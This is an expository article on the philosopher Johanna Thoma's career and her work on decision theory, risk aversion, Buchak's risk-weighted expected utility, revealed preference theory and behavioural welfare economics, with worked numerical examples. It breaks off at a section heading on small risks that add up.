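# Johanna Thoma: career and work on rational choice, risk, public policy and artificial agents

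## Who is Johanna Thoma, and how did she come to Bayreuth?

Johanna Thoma is a philosopher who works on decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of economics. She has been Professor of Ethics at the University of Bayreuth, in Germany, since March 2023, and taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) before that. Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are uncertain what their choices will bring about. Economists use it to model consumers and investors, and governments use it to assess policies. Philosophers ask whether its rules really are rules of rationality. Thoma has written a good deal on that question, especially on how cautious a reasonable person may be about risk and whether the answer changes when somebody chooses on behalf of others.

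### Oxford, Rotterdam and Toronto

Thoma took her bachelor's degree at Oxford and then a master's in philosophy and economics at Erasmus University Rotterdam, according to a University of Bayreuth profile. Economics students learn early on that rational people follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Studying philosophy at the same time "got me puzzled about the conceptual underpinnings" of that theory, she told U of T News in *Johanna Thoma tackles decision theory, from how we live our lives*, and she was excited to find a branch of philosophy that examined it critically. The puzzles that held her attention were often everyday ones, such as whether to wear her bicycle helmet today, when the risk of an accident today seems worth taking but the risk of riding all year without a helmet seems reckless. She tentatively concluded that rationality is "more permissive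 than I learned as an undergraduate in economics", and much of what she has published since defends some version of that idea.

She chose Toronto because it looked strong in every area. Her first two degrees had covered mostly ethics, political philosophy and philosophy of science, and she thought an academic philosopher needed a broader training. She did not go there for decision theory and had no particular supervisor in mind. Her supervisor became Sergio Tenenbaum, who, with Diana Raffman, has argued that people with vague long-term goals may sometimes act against their preferences of the moment. In the acknowledgements to her dissertation, *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) credits him with inspiring much of the thinking in it, some of which goes back to a seminar on rationality over time that she took with him and Julia Nefsky in 2013.

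Nefsky also sat on her committee, with Jonathan Weisberg and Joseph Heath. All three read drafts of every part and sent written comments. Weisberg and Thoma also wrote a paper on risk-weighted expected utility theory, Lara Buchak's alternative to the standard theory, which lets agents give extra weight to the worse outcomes. He was one of the two editors of the handbook for which Thoma wrote a long survey of decision theory, and passages of that survey went into her dissertation.

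As a student, she spent two semesters visiting the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP) and also visited the University of Konstanz. Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intention and planning, hosted her at Stanford in early 2016. He read her drafts and discussed them with her at length, and she developed several of her dissertation's core ideas while taking his seminar on the rationality of plans. The Balzan Foundation funded the visit, probably because of her work on a Toronto project attached to the philosopher Ian Hacking's 2014 Balzan Prize. The foundation's *Styles of Reasoning* (2024) lists her among the project's researchers.

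Two papers Thoma published in 2015 differ a little from the rest of her work. In "The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited", she criticises a model by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon in which science does best if every scientist explores novel approaches, and attributes that result to implausible modelling choices. "Bargaining and the Impartiality of the Social Contract" concerns contractarianism, the attempt to derive morality from rationality alone, and its need to show that self-interested bargainers would agree on an impartial division.

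The LSE offered her a post before she had finished her doctorate, and in the dissertation she thanks her new employer for forcing her to write it quickly. She argues in it that the core rules of standard decision theory bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable. The University of Toronto's *Dr. Johanna Thoma wins Governor General's Gold Medal* (2017) reports that the dissertation won her the medal, a Canadian award for academic excellence among graduate students, and that she received it at a ceremony on 25 May 2017. A year later the philosophy department also gave the dissertation its David Savan prize.

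### London and Bayreuth

Thoma joined the LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method as an assistant professor in 2016 and became an associate professor in 2020. Karl Popper founded the department, which still combines philosophy of science with moral and political philosophy, a mix that suited her. In her first year there, she said the LSE probably had the world's biggest concentration of people working on problems like hers. In *LSE then and now*, written for the school's magazine in January 2021, Thoma (2021) described her research on how far economic theories can accommodate people's aversion to risk, whether that aversion is rationally and morally permissible, and how governments ought to manage risk. By then she was directing the school's new degree in philosophy, politics and economics and teaching courses on the philosophy of economics and on philosophy for public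 policy.

Thoma turned to policy deliberately. She had told U of T News that governments often judge policies one at a time and over short periods, when they could judge them as packages or over decades, and that she wanted to find out when the difference matters. The bicycle helmet example raises the same problem on a small scale.

Thoma also wrote with two LSE colleagues, Liam Kofi Bright and Jonathan Parry, on a different problem of public policy, the private funding of research. Their 2023 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy*, responds to an article by the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein. Chater and Loewenstein had argued that businesses opposed to regulation exploit research on "i-frame" measures, such as nudges, which try to change how individuals behave, to draw attention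 away from "s-frame" measures, which change the system people live under. They objected chiefly that i-frame measures do little for people's welfare. Bright, Parry and Thoma think this objection is sound but too narrow, because when wealthy companies steer policy, citizens also lose control over their common affairs and no longer have a roughly equal say in them. Private money can also bias the findings of research, not just the choice of questions. In pharmaceutical research, scientists with industry ties reach conclusions that favour industry much more often, even where nobody can point to a biased method. Chater and Loewenstein wanted behavioural scientists to be aware of the danger and resist it. Bright, Parry and Thoma point out that this is itself an i-frame remedy, and they call for rules that would shield research from private influence. Their criticism is fair, though they have no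 room in a short commentary to say what such rules would be.

While at the LSE, Thoma also held visiting positions at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies in April 2019 and at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2022. She presented her work on artificial agents at both institutes, and told the Oxford audience that she was relatively new to those debates and came to them from decision theory.

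She took up the chair at Bayreuth on 1 March 2023. She already knew the university from giving guest lectures there during her doctorate. She told its press office it was clear to her that if she went to Germany at all, it would be to Bayreuth. She also called interdisciplinarity "a great asset" and cited the university's Philosophy and Economics programme as an excellent example of how her research can feed into teaching.

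She kept her ties to London and Munich. On her university page, *Prof. Dr. Johanna Thoma*, she describes herself as a visiting professor at the LSE and an external member of the MCMP. She also says there that she co-chairs the European Philosophy of Science Association's Women's Caucus and sits on the board of the International Network for Economic Method. She lists herself as book reviews editor of the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, but that may be out of date. The journal listed her in that post in 2023, with Conrad Heilmann of Rotterdam, but in 2024 it placed her in a longer list of senior names, apparently its advisory editors, so she has probably left the reviews post. She still held the Bayreuth chair in May 2026, when the *Chair Ethics* section of the university's publication database, ERef Bayreuth, listed her with a new paper from that year.

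### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

The theory that puzzled Thoma as a student began with gambling. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat discussed the idea that a gambler should choose the bet with the highest expected winnings, which are the sum of each possible prize multiplied by its probability. Nicolas Bernoulli later imagined a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. The expected prize is infinite, so the rule implies that a player should pay any price to play, yet most people would pay only a small sum. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer therefore proposed replacing money with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person, which need not rise in proportion to the money.

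In her handbook survey, Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, explains the modern theory with the choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. Suppose the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. A year on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, a year on an unseaworthy one 20, and a year at home 100 whatever the state of the boat. The boat then scores 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100. In general, the expected utility of an act A is

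EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oₘ),

where S₁ to Sₘ are the possible states of the world, p(S₁) is the probability of the first state, and u(O₁) is the utility of what A leads to in that state. Expected utility theory is the view that a rational person chooses an act for which this sum is highest.

The formula doesn't settle what anyone should want. Somebody who enjoys storms and repairs could give the leaky boat the higher number. Most decision theorists therefore treat the theory as an account of instrumental rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Philosophers associate the idea with David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. But as Thoma points out in her dissertation, a decision theorist need not accept that ends are beyond rational criticism, and can leave that criticism to another theory.

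When outcomes are uncertain, people often turn down the option that pays more on average. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who prefers a sure £100 to a 50% chance of £300. The gamble has an expected value of £150, so this person gives up £50 on average to avoid the risk of going home with nothing. Such a person is risk averse, meaning they accept a lower expected amount of a good in return for less spread in the possible outcomes.

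Expected utility theory can accommodate the choice if each further pound is worth less to the person than the one before. Suppose the utility of a win is the square root of its amount in pounds, ignoring the person's other wealth. The sure £100 then has a utility of √100 = 10. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √300 + 0.5 × √0, or about 8.66, so the person prefers the sure sum. The first £100 adds 10 units of utility and the next £200 adds only about 7.3, which is too little to justify an even chance of missing out on the first 10. A person with this utility function would give up the gamble for any sure sum above £75.

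This textbook explanation of risk aversion works less well than it seems to. Thoma cites a calculation by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about a person who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even bet of losing $10 or winning $11. If the declining value of extra money explains the refusal, the same person must also refuse every even bet that risks a loss of $100, however large the prize. Plenty of people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse all the larger ones. Something other than the declining value of money must therefore contribute to at least some cautious choices.

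In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma imagines a patient who values every remaining year of life equally and has to choose between two treatments. One would certainly shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise would not shorten it, so the expected loss is 1.8 years. Many people would find it reasonable to accept the certain loss. Diminishing value of additional years can't explain that choice, because this patient values each year equally. A patient who makes it shows pure risk aversion, which is risk aversion about value itself.

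Whether the patient is irrational under expected utility theory depends on what "utility" means. On the reading that Thoma calls realist or substantive, utility measures how much a person values an outcome, or how strongly she desires it, which is a fact that exists before anyone constructs a utility function. (Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure, but modern realists mostly avoid this because it would make a real sacrifice for somebody else irrational.) The patient values all years alike, so utility must fall by one unit for each year lost. The certain loss then has a utility of −2, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × −18 = −1.8. The gamble's expected utility is higher, so on this reading a patient who declines it is irrational. A dislike of the spread between outcomes cannot change this result, because expected utility depends only on the values and probabilities.

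Constructivists about utility start instead with the person's preferences among risky options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a function u such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected u. One axiom, transitivity, is that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Another, independence, is that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. For a constructivist, the resulting numbers are only a convenient summary of the preferences. The cautious patient's preferences can be summarized this way too. Suppose the utility lost is the square of the years lost. Losing two years then means losing 4 units of utility, and losing 18 years means losing 324, so the gamble has an expected loss of 32.4 units and the patient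 does well to avoid it. The utility curve bends even though she values every year the same, because it now reflects her caution as well as her values.

So only the realist reading rules out pure risk aversion. Constructivists agree that nobody who follows the theory can be risk-averse about utility, but they don't treat utility as a measure of value, so this doesn't limit how cautious people can be about value. The theory still rules out some patterns of caution, because independence excludes some combinations of choices that many people find sensible.

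This tolerance has a drawback for constructivists. If utility only restates a person's preferences, advising her to maximise it amounts to advising her to keep those preferences in line with the axioms, and if her preferences break the axioms, she has no utility function to maximise. The theory then looks more like an account of coherent preferences than of means and ends. Realists can more easily claim to have a theory of instrumental rationality, because their utilities can stand for a person's ends, but they need an argument that only the expected amount of value should count. Thoma reports one from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that if utility covers everything a person cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much of it she will get, and that there are mathematical grounds for taking the probability-weighted average to be that estimate. But the cautious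 patient can agree that 1.8 years is the best estimate of what she would lose by taking the gamble, and still refuse it because she might lose 18.

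## Does rationality require people to maximise expected utility?

Pettigrew argues directly that only the expected amount of value should count. More often, defenders of expected utility theory devise a series of choices in which someone who breaks one of its rules loses something and gets nothing in return. Thoma concluded from studying these sure-loss arguments that the theory binds only people who want stable dispositions.

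The answer depends on three rules: maximisation, transitivity and separability. Maximisation forbids choosing an option when you prefer another available one. Transitivity forbids preferences that run in a circle. Separability requires that a preference between two prospects not depend on what happens in states where they give the same result, and the independence axiom is one version of it. Thoma reasons that if all three are rules of instrumental rationality, each must be defended by showing that following it serves a person's ends. That defence requires an account of what a person's ends are.

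Most decision theorists judge a person's choices by her preferences over the options in front of her, each described in full. On that view, maximisation hardly needs defending. Thoma thinks the standard should be more basic desires for simpler things, such as a short commute or a nice view. People moving to a new city rarely have a ready-made preference between complete lives in different apartments. They work one out from what they want, and they can get it wrong. Similarly, someone who prefers the canteen's salad because she cares most about healthy food makes a mistake if she sticks to that preference on the day the salad is Wurstsalat, which is mostly sausage.

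### Three trades

Thoma's main example is a tenant choosing between three apartments at the same rent. Apartment A has 40 square metres, a garden view and a five-minute commute. B has 70 square metres, a view of the skyline, a lake and woods, and an hour's commute. C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a half-hour commute. The tenant prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B because it is bigger and closer to work, and A to C for its view and very short commute. These preferences form a cycle, although each makes sense on its own.

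Suppose she starts with A. The rental agency offers her B in exchange for A, then C in exchange for B, and she accepts both times. Finally it offers her A in return for C and a $25 fee. She would rather have A and be $25 poorer than stay in C, so she pays. She preferred each trade to keeping what she had, but she ends up with her original apartment and $25 less. The agency could repeat the process, which is why decision theorists call this a money pump. Many of them take it to show that circular preferences are irrational.

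If her preferences over outcomes are the only standard, it is hard to say what she did wrong. There are now four outcomes: A, B, C, and A with the fee paid. She prefers A with the fee to C, but she prefers both A and B to A with the fee. She prefers C to B, but she prefers A to C, with or without the fee. A with the fee and C are each better than one alternative and worse than two, so they do equally well by that standard, yet nobody thinks it foolish to end up with C. Some philosophers reply that a person with circular preferences is irrational because, whatever she picks, she would have preferred something else. Thoma answers that this only makes maximisation a bad rule for her. Its defenders can't assume it to prove that preferences must be transitive, because they justified it for people whose preferences were already transitive.

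Paying the $25 was foolish because the tenant wants money and got nothing for it. Thoma accepts this explanation, which appeals to a basic desire. In her view, a series of choices is irrational if it makes you lose something you want for no gain, when you could have avoided the loss by steps that your desires supported at the time.

If desires are the standard, though, the argument fails at a different step, the assumption that the tenant would make every trade she prefers. Her desires for space, a view and a short commute probably don't determine a single ranking of the apartments, and if several rankings fit those desires equally well, she does nothing wrong by acting on one she doesn't hold. She can accept B, accept C, and then refuse to pay for A even though she prefers it, so she keeps her $25 without giving up her circular preferences.

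Foresight alone would not always save her. Suppose the agency will make exactly three offers and will repeat any offer she refuses. If she expects to follow her preferences later on, she can predict that refusing the first offer would eventually leave her with C, while accepting it would lead to A with the fee. She prefers the latter, so she knowingly enters the money pump. To escape, she must at some point act against her preferences or change them for the occasion. One way is what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice, which means choosing a plan for the whole series and sticking to it. Critics consider this irrational because it can require people to choose an option they disprefer. But this criticism relies on preferences as the standard, and by that standard nothing was wrong with paying the $25.

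Thoma then tries to build the strongest case for the orthodox rules. Many economists define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. On this definition the tenant can't refuse a trade she prefers, because refusing shows that her preference has changed. She can still change her preference for one afternoon and then change it back. But if she wants her dispositions to stay the same over time and across situations, doing so frustrates that desire, and she does better to adopt a ranking without circles and keep it. Thoma sees something attractive in this wish to be settled, but thinks a theory about means can't require anyone to have it.

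Stable preferences also have a practical advantage. People forget old offers and fail to foresee new ones, and someone with a fixed ranking can't fall into a money pump by accident. Thoma sets this aside because the money-pump argument concerns people who know what choices are coming, and because a fixed ranking restricts their choices even when nobody is trying to exploit them. This seems a little hasty, since real tenants do forget, and a fixed ranking could protect them whether or not they care about stability for its own sake. Still, this would only make consistency a sensible habit with exceptions, which is much less than the orthodox theory claims.

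### What separability forbids

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to separability in 1953. In it, people choose first between lotteries W and X, and then between Y and Z. A draw from 100 tickets determines the prize.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| X | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
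| Y | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Z | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose X, the sure million, over W and then choose Y over Z. Separability forbids this combination. W and X pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and so do Y and Z, so those tickets should make no difference to either choice. On the other eleven tickets W is identical to Y and X is identical to Z, so anyone who chooses X should also choose Z. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility, because preferring X to W requires 0.11 · u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0), and preferring Y to Z requires it to be smaller.

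The sure-loss argument against these preferences works much like the money pump. Thoma imagines Rory, who prefers X and Y. He will choose between Y and Z, but only after learning whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, he will face a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and he will want the certain million. Beforehand he would rather have Y, so he pays a small fee to commit himself to it. Whichever ticket comes up, he is worse off by the fee than if he had chosen the gamble on $5 million without paying.

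Thoma agrees that paying is irrational. But Rory could resolve to gamble and follow through, or he could decline to pay and take the million if he gets the chance. Neither option guarantees a loss, and he can take either without adopting separable preferences in general. So separability, like transitivity, is a requirement only for people who want to treat the same prospects the same way every time.

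The argument assumes that the desires that set the standard concern outcomes, not the riskiness of a prospect itself, which some philosophers reject. Thoma makes this assumption because almost no rule would hold without it. A person who loved certainty for its own sake could turn down an offer of free coffee on the subway on rainy days because it made her journey less predictable, and a theory about means would not count her as irrational. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley have argued that chances can matter to people in their own right. If they are right, rationality may be even more permissive than Thoma says, which would be a bigger problem for defenders of expected utility theory than for her.

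Thoma does set some limits on which risks are rational to take. Someone who wants only muffins may rationally give up 40 of them for a coin toss that could win 100, or may decline, but would normally be irrational to give up 99.

Thoma developed this material in several papers. "Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality" (2018) is about whether it is irrational to give in to a passing change of preference, and "Instrumental Rationality Without Separability" (2018) argues against separability. The most widely discussed part of the thesis is probably its last chapter, in which she criticises the leading alternative to expected utility theory.

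### Samuelson's colleague

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson reported that, over lunch, he had offered a colleague a bet with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The series is attractive because it has an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall, which would require him to win fewer than 34 of the bets.

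Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser could not have these preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. However much money such a person has after 99 bets, he would refuse another, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

Buchak's theory, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), can make sense of the colleague. List the possible outcomes of a gamble from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let q₂ be the probability of getting x₂ or better, q₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

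REU = u(x₁) + r(q₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

Suppose the colleague has this risk function and values every dollar equally. One bet is then worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25 to him, so he refuses it. Two bets can end in a loss of $200, a gain of $100 or a gain of $400, and are worth −200 + 0.75² × 300 + 0.25² × 300 = −12.5. Three are worth about +9, and a hundred about +4,155. (Thoma gives a slightly lower figure, $4,004.56, which does not affect her argument.) With r(p) = p², the value of a gamble is what he would get on average if he played it twice and had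 to keep the worse result. This is a heavy penalty on a single bet, but over a hundred bets good and bad luck largely cancel out, so it takes only about $845 off the expected $5,000.

The same risk function can produce the Allais preferences. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then X scores 1 against 0.9901 for W, and Y scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for Z.

In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that the theory nevertheless fails to offer a true alternative to expected utility theory. She mainly objects that examples like the colleague's treat a choice as the only one a person will ever face. People take risks all the time, such as when they invest their savings or pick a restaurant. They take hundreds of gambles over the years, even if nobody ever offers them a hundred at once.

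Suppose the colleague gets Samuelson's offer on a hundred consecutive days. If he works backwards from the last day and always follows his preferences about what is still to come, he will refuse every bet. Knowing this, he would pay up to about $4,155 in advance to bind himself to accepting them all. That would be another sure loss, because he could accept them all without paying. Defenders of theories like Buchak's therefore tend to recommend resolute choice, which here means judging the whole course of action and accepting every bet.

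The next question is how long a course of action a person should consider. According to a common view, which Buchak shares, people should include everything relevant to their decision. Thoma counts a detail as relevant if including it would change the choice. Future bets are relevant in this sense, and so are risks that don't involve money, because the risk function applies only after everything a person cares about has been converted into utility. Suppose a risky way of getting to work and a risky restaurant both have the same utilities as Samuelson's bet. Someone who considers two commutes together will choose the safe option both times, but if she also includes lunch, she will take the risk all three times.

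A resolute person who follows Buchak's theory should therefore consider all the risks of her life together. Buchak proved that a gamble's value per round approaches its expected utility as the number of rounds grows without limit. In the colleague's case, the value per bet rises from −$25 for one bet to about $42 for a hundred, with a limit of $50. If he looks far enough ahead, he should accept Samuelson's bet today, as a person who maximised expected money would. The theory then no longer justifies the refusal it seemed to explain, and expected utility theory is simpler.

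This argument is strong for small, frequent risks but weaker for large, rare ones, and Thoma admits that she is partly speculating when she extends it from repeated bets to the mixed risks of a whole life. Suppose the colleague can also take one bet a hundred times as large, to win $20,000 or lose $10,000. With r(p) = p², adding it to the hundred small bets cuts the value of the package from about $4,155 to about $2,077, so he should still turn it down, although it has an expected gain of $5,000. Choosing a career or buying a house may be more like the large bet than the small ones. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, also concludes that long-run arguments do not justify rejecting theories that allow risk aversion.

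### Buchak's replies and the case for permissiveness

Buchak suggested in her book that people should group decisions that concern the same kind of value and may treat unrelated ones separately. This would stop lunch from affecting the commute. Thoma replies that Buchak's theory gives no basis for the separation, since the risk function links any two risks once they are measured in utility. Buchak also allowed that it might be rational to decide step by step instead of resolutely. But someone who always decides step by step will pay to restrict his own later choices, as the colleague would.

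Buchak's followers could relax the assumptions further, and let people consider as much or as little of the future as they like, or depart from their plans. Thoma thinks that rationality allows at least some of this. But the risk function would then be much less informative. Buchak meant it to describe a fairly stable trait, where a person falls between prudence and venturesomeness. With the looser assumptions, a very cautious person who viewed the hundred bets together could accept them all, while a bolder person who viewed them one at a time could refuse them all. Buchak can't easily accept this result, because she regards sensitivity to framing as irrational.

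The Allais lotteries involve stakes too large to average out over most lifetimes, so the long-run argument may not undermine Buchak's treatment of them. Thoma and Weisberg had already criticised that treatment on other grounds in "Risk Writ Large" (2017). They used a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage, which Thoma explains in her handbook survey. A small-world problem simplifies the choice, while a grand-world problem specifies everything that might matter to the person. Lottery X looks certain only in the small world, since a person who wins a million still doesn't know how the rest of her life will go. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Thoma and Weisberg argue that Buchak's theory is by nature about the grand world, and that the model in her book is risk-seeking when the Allais lotteries are described in one natural way as grand-world problems. Buchak offered two replies,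 and "No Escape from Allais" (2020), also by Thoma and Weisberg, sets out technical and philosophical problems for both. A result about one model and one description doesn't show that every risk function would fail, but it does mean that Buchak can't rely on the simple version of the paradox to support her theory.

Thoma agrees with Buchak that reasonable people can differ in how cautious they are, and she says that Buchak's theory does well if it is only meant to express this permissiveness. She objects to the formula. It fits only people whose preferences satisfy a weaker form of separability, and Thoma doubts that anyone can justify even that as a general rule of instrumental rationality. She also doesn't see whom the formula would describe, because people who want to treat the same prospects alike on every occasion have reason to follow expected utility theory, and everyone else's choices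 may vary too much for a single risk function to capture. This is perhaps too pessimistic, because a formula that predicted how people treat rare, large gambles would be useful even if it failed for small ones.

Thoma's own view is looser than either theory, and it suits the everyday puzzles that first interested her. She imagines a pedestrian who can save a 200-metre walk by jaywalking, at a 0.01% risk of being hit by a car. The risk seems worth taking today, but jaywalking every day for a year raises it to about 3.6%, which may well seem too much. On Thoma's view, the pedestrian may jaywalk on some days and take the longer way on others, as long as the total risk doesn't become extreme. The same would apply to cycling without a helmet.

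## How should economists and governments use people's preferences?

When an economist says a commuter prefers the train to the bus, the economist may mean that the commuter judges the train better, all things considered, or only that the commuter takes the train when both are available. The second reading belongs to revealed preference theory, the view that preferences are just patterns in people's choices. It appeals to economists because they can observe what people buy but not what people think. Most philosophers who write on the subject reject it, but Thoma is one of the few who defend it.

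The critics' main complaint is that the theory depends on beliefs, although it was supposed to do without mental states. Suppose a shopper who dislikes decaffeinated coffee picks up a packet of it, thinking it is ordinary coffee. Her choice seems to reveal a preference she doesn't have, and an economist can avoid the error only by considering what she believed. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes "a limited mentalism" about the options. Economists have to describe the options as the shopper sees them, so she chose what she took to be ordinary coffee. But Thoma thinks her preference can still be no more than a disposition to choose one such option over another, and that economists can keep their standard methods and their main reasons for using them.

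The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks preferences are judgements about how alternatives compare in every respect that matters to a person. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) replies to Thoma and two other critics and stands by his verdict that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, also argues that the recent defences fail. Thoma's concession has a drawback, because two shoppers can leave with the same packet after choosing different options, and economists can't see the difference in sales data. This hardly matters for forecasting coffee sales, since most buyers know what they are buying, but it matters more to a government that wants to know what would be good for people, because it has to distinguish what they want from what they chose by mistake.

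### Correcting people's choices

Welfare economists usually judge policies by how well they serve people's preferences. In *Can welfare economics avoid paternalism after the behavioural turn?*, Thoma (2022) gives the example of an office where everybody prefers full-fat milk, so these economists would recommend it for the office fridge. They aim to avoid paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. But Thoma admits that her own choice of milk depends a lot on the coffee machine's default setting and on whether something has just reminded her to live more healthily, so it is unclear which of her preferences an economist should serve.

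Behavioural economists usually try to work out what a person would choose if they made no mistakes. The economist Robert Sugden and two colleagues call this preference purification, and object that it assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us. Thoma discusses Sugden's criticism at length in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) and calls it powerful. Defenders of purification reply that they leave people's ends alone and only help them choose better means, which Thoma calls means paternalism. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges this way, as measures that make people better off by their own standards.

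One of the more sophisticated methods of purification relies on prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation. They give losses extra weight and treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed using the theory to correct choices. An economist first fits it to a person's choices, which yields a utility function, a measure of loss aversion and a set of distorted probabilities. The economist then keeps only the utility function and uses it with the true probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option. The option with the highest expected utility is supposed to be the one the person should have chosen.

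Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, tests this idea on the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally. Offered 47 cookies for certain or a 50% chance of 100, he takes the 47. He would switch to the gamble only if the sure offer fell below 45. Suppose an economist using prospect theory explains this by assigning one unit of utility to each cookie and a weight of 0.45 to the 50% chance. The gamble then scores 0.45 × 100 = 45, which is less than 47. The economist corrects the weight to the true probability, which raises the score to 0.5 × 100 = 50, and concludes that the Cookie Monster should have taken the gamble.

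Thoma thinks this correction is objectionable even if the utility function is right about how much he values cookies, in which case it respects his ends and overrides only his choice of means. Taking the sure 47 was a reasonable way to pursue cookies, so making him gamble doesn't help him pursue them any better. She compares it to forcing someone onto the right-hand road when the left-hand road leads to the same place equally well. Expected utility theory doesn't require the gamble either, because his utility curve can bend to reflect caution, as the cautious patient's did. For example, if his utility is the number of cookies raised to the power 0.87, the sure 47 have higher expected utility than the gamble. Thoma therefore recommends that anyone who must correct people's choices find the version of expected utility theory that fits those choices most closely, and change as little as possible.

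She also doubts that the method can identify people's ends. Two people may make the same choices even though one cares only about money and the other also cares about keeping the chance of a loss low. Prospect theory gives both the same utility function, and the correction then overrides one of the second person's ends. Bleichrodt and his colleagues anticipated part of this problem, writing that if people have intrinsic reasons to mind losses more than gains, this belongs to their genuine utility and needs no correcting. Thoma answers that economists can rarely tell from choices alone whether someone has such reasons. She cites some evidence for the method, including a study in which utilities from prospect theory matched people's judgements about riskless outcomes, but that study used only simple gambles with two possible gains.

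Thoma's own recommendation is weakest when people really are confused. Someone may pay far too much to insure against a one-in-ten-thousand accident because they can't grasp how unlikely it is. The closest-fitting model would represent their confusion as caution and so preserve it. Thoma accepts that distorted probabilities may partly reflect mistakes, and argues only that they are unlikely to reflect mistakes alone. That is enough to reject a correction applied to everybody, but it doesn't show that the closest-fitting model is best for any particular person.

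### Vague preferences

The closest-fitting model still gives each person a single precise ranking of the options. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that many people have no such ranking. Someone looking for a tasteful flat might compare a long row of flats running from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each differing from the next by as little as one golden door handle. They are indifferent between any two neighbouring flats but prefer the last to the first. Expected utility theory rules out this pattern, so they would have to draw a line somewhere, and nothing in their taste determines where. Similarly, people with the usual pair of preferences in the Allais lotteries can become consistent by choosing the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times, but Thoma suspects that often neither is truer to their attitudes.

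Thoma grants for the sake of argument that rational people must have precise preferences, but it is a fallacy to conclude that economists can already measure their welfare precisely. A person who ought to settle on one of several rankings has not yet done so. Many earlier critics had said that economists lack the means to discover people's true preferences, but Thoma argues that people sometimes have no precise preferences to discover. This also weakens her earlier recommendation to use the closest-fitting model. That model may still be the least intrusive correction, but it doesn't show what people with vague preferences really want.

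Economists who choose a ranking anyway are likely to bring in values of their own. Thoma gives the example of writers on nudging who assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier of two snacks. She reports that Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, would use additional reasons to choose a ranking when consistency does not determine one. Thoma agrees that there may be good reasons to favour health, but says that economists who rely on them are no longer measuring people's interests as people themselves see them. She thinks these economists should say so openly and accept democratic control. She also suggests using a framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which leaves two options unranked if people's choices between them vary with context and nobody can identify a mistake.

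An incomplete ranking is a problem for governments, because a canteen has to put something at eye level and a pension scheme needs some default. Thoma replies that the framework still gives advice where people's interests are clear, and cites work by Bernheim and others on pension defaults. Where they are unclear, somebody has to make a political choice, which a precise measure of welfare would only have hidden.

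Thoma accepts that people sometimes make mistakes a government could help with. In "Some Mistakes Are Irreducibly Diachronic", which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, she agrees that behavioural economists have been too quick to call single choices mistaken, but argues that by concentrating on single choices they have also overlooked mistakes that occur over time and can't be reduced to an error at any one moment. For example, buying a chocolate bar at the checkout every day for ten years could be a mistake even if no single purchase was. To correct this, a government would have to influence the whole pattern of choices. It would need to know more about people's long-term aims than it needs for an ordinary nudge, and would probably have to interfere more.

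### Small risks that add up

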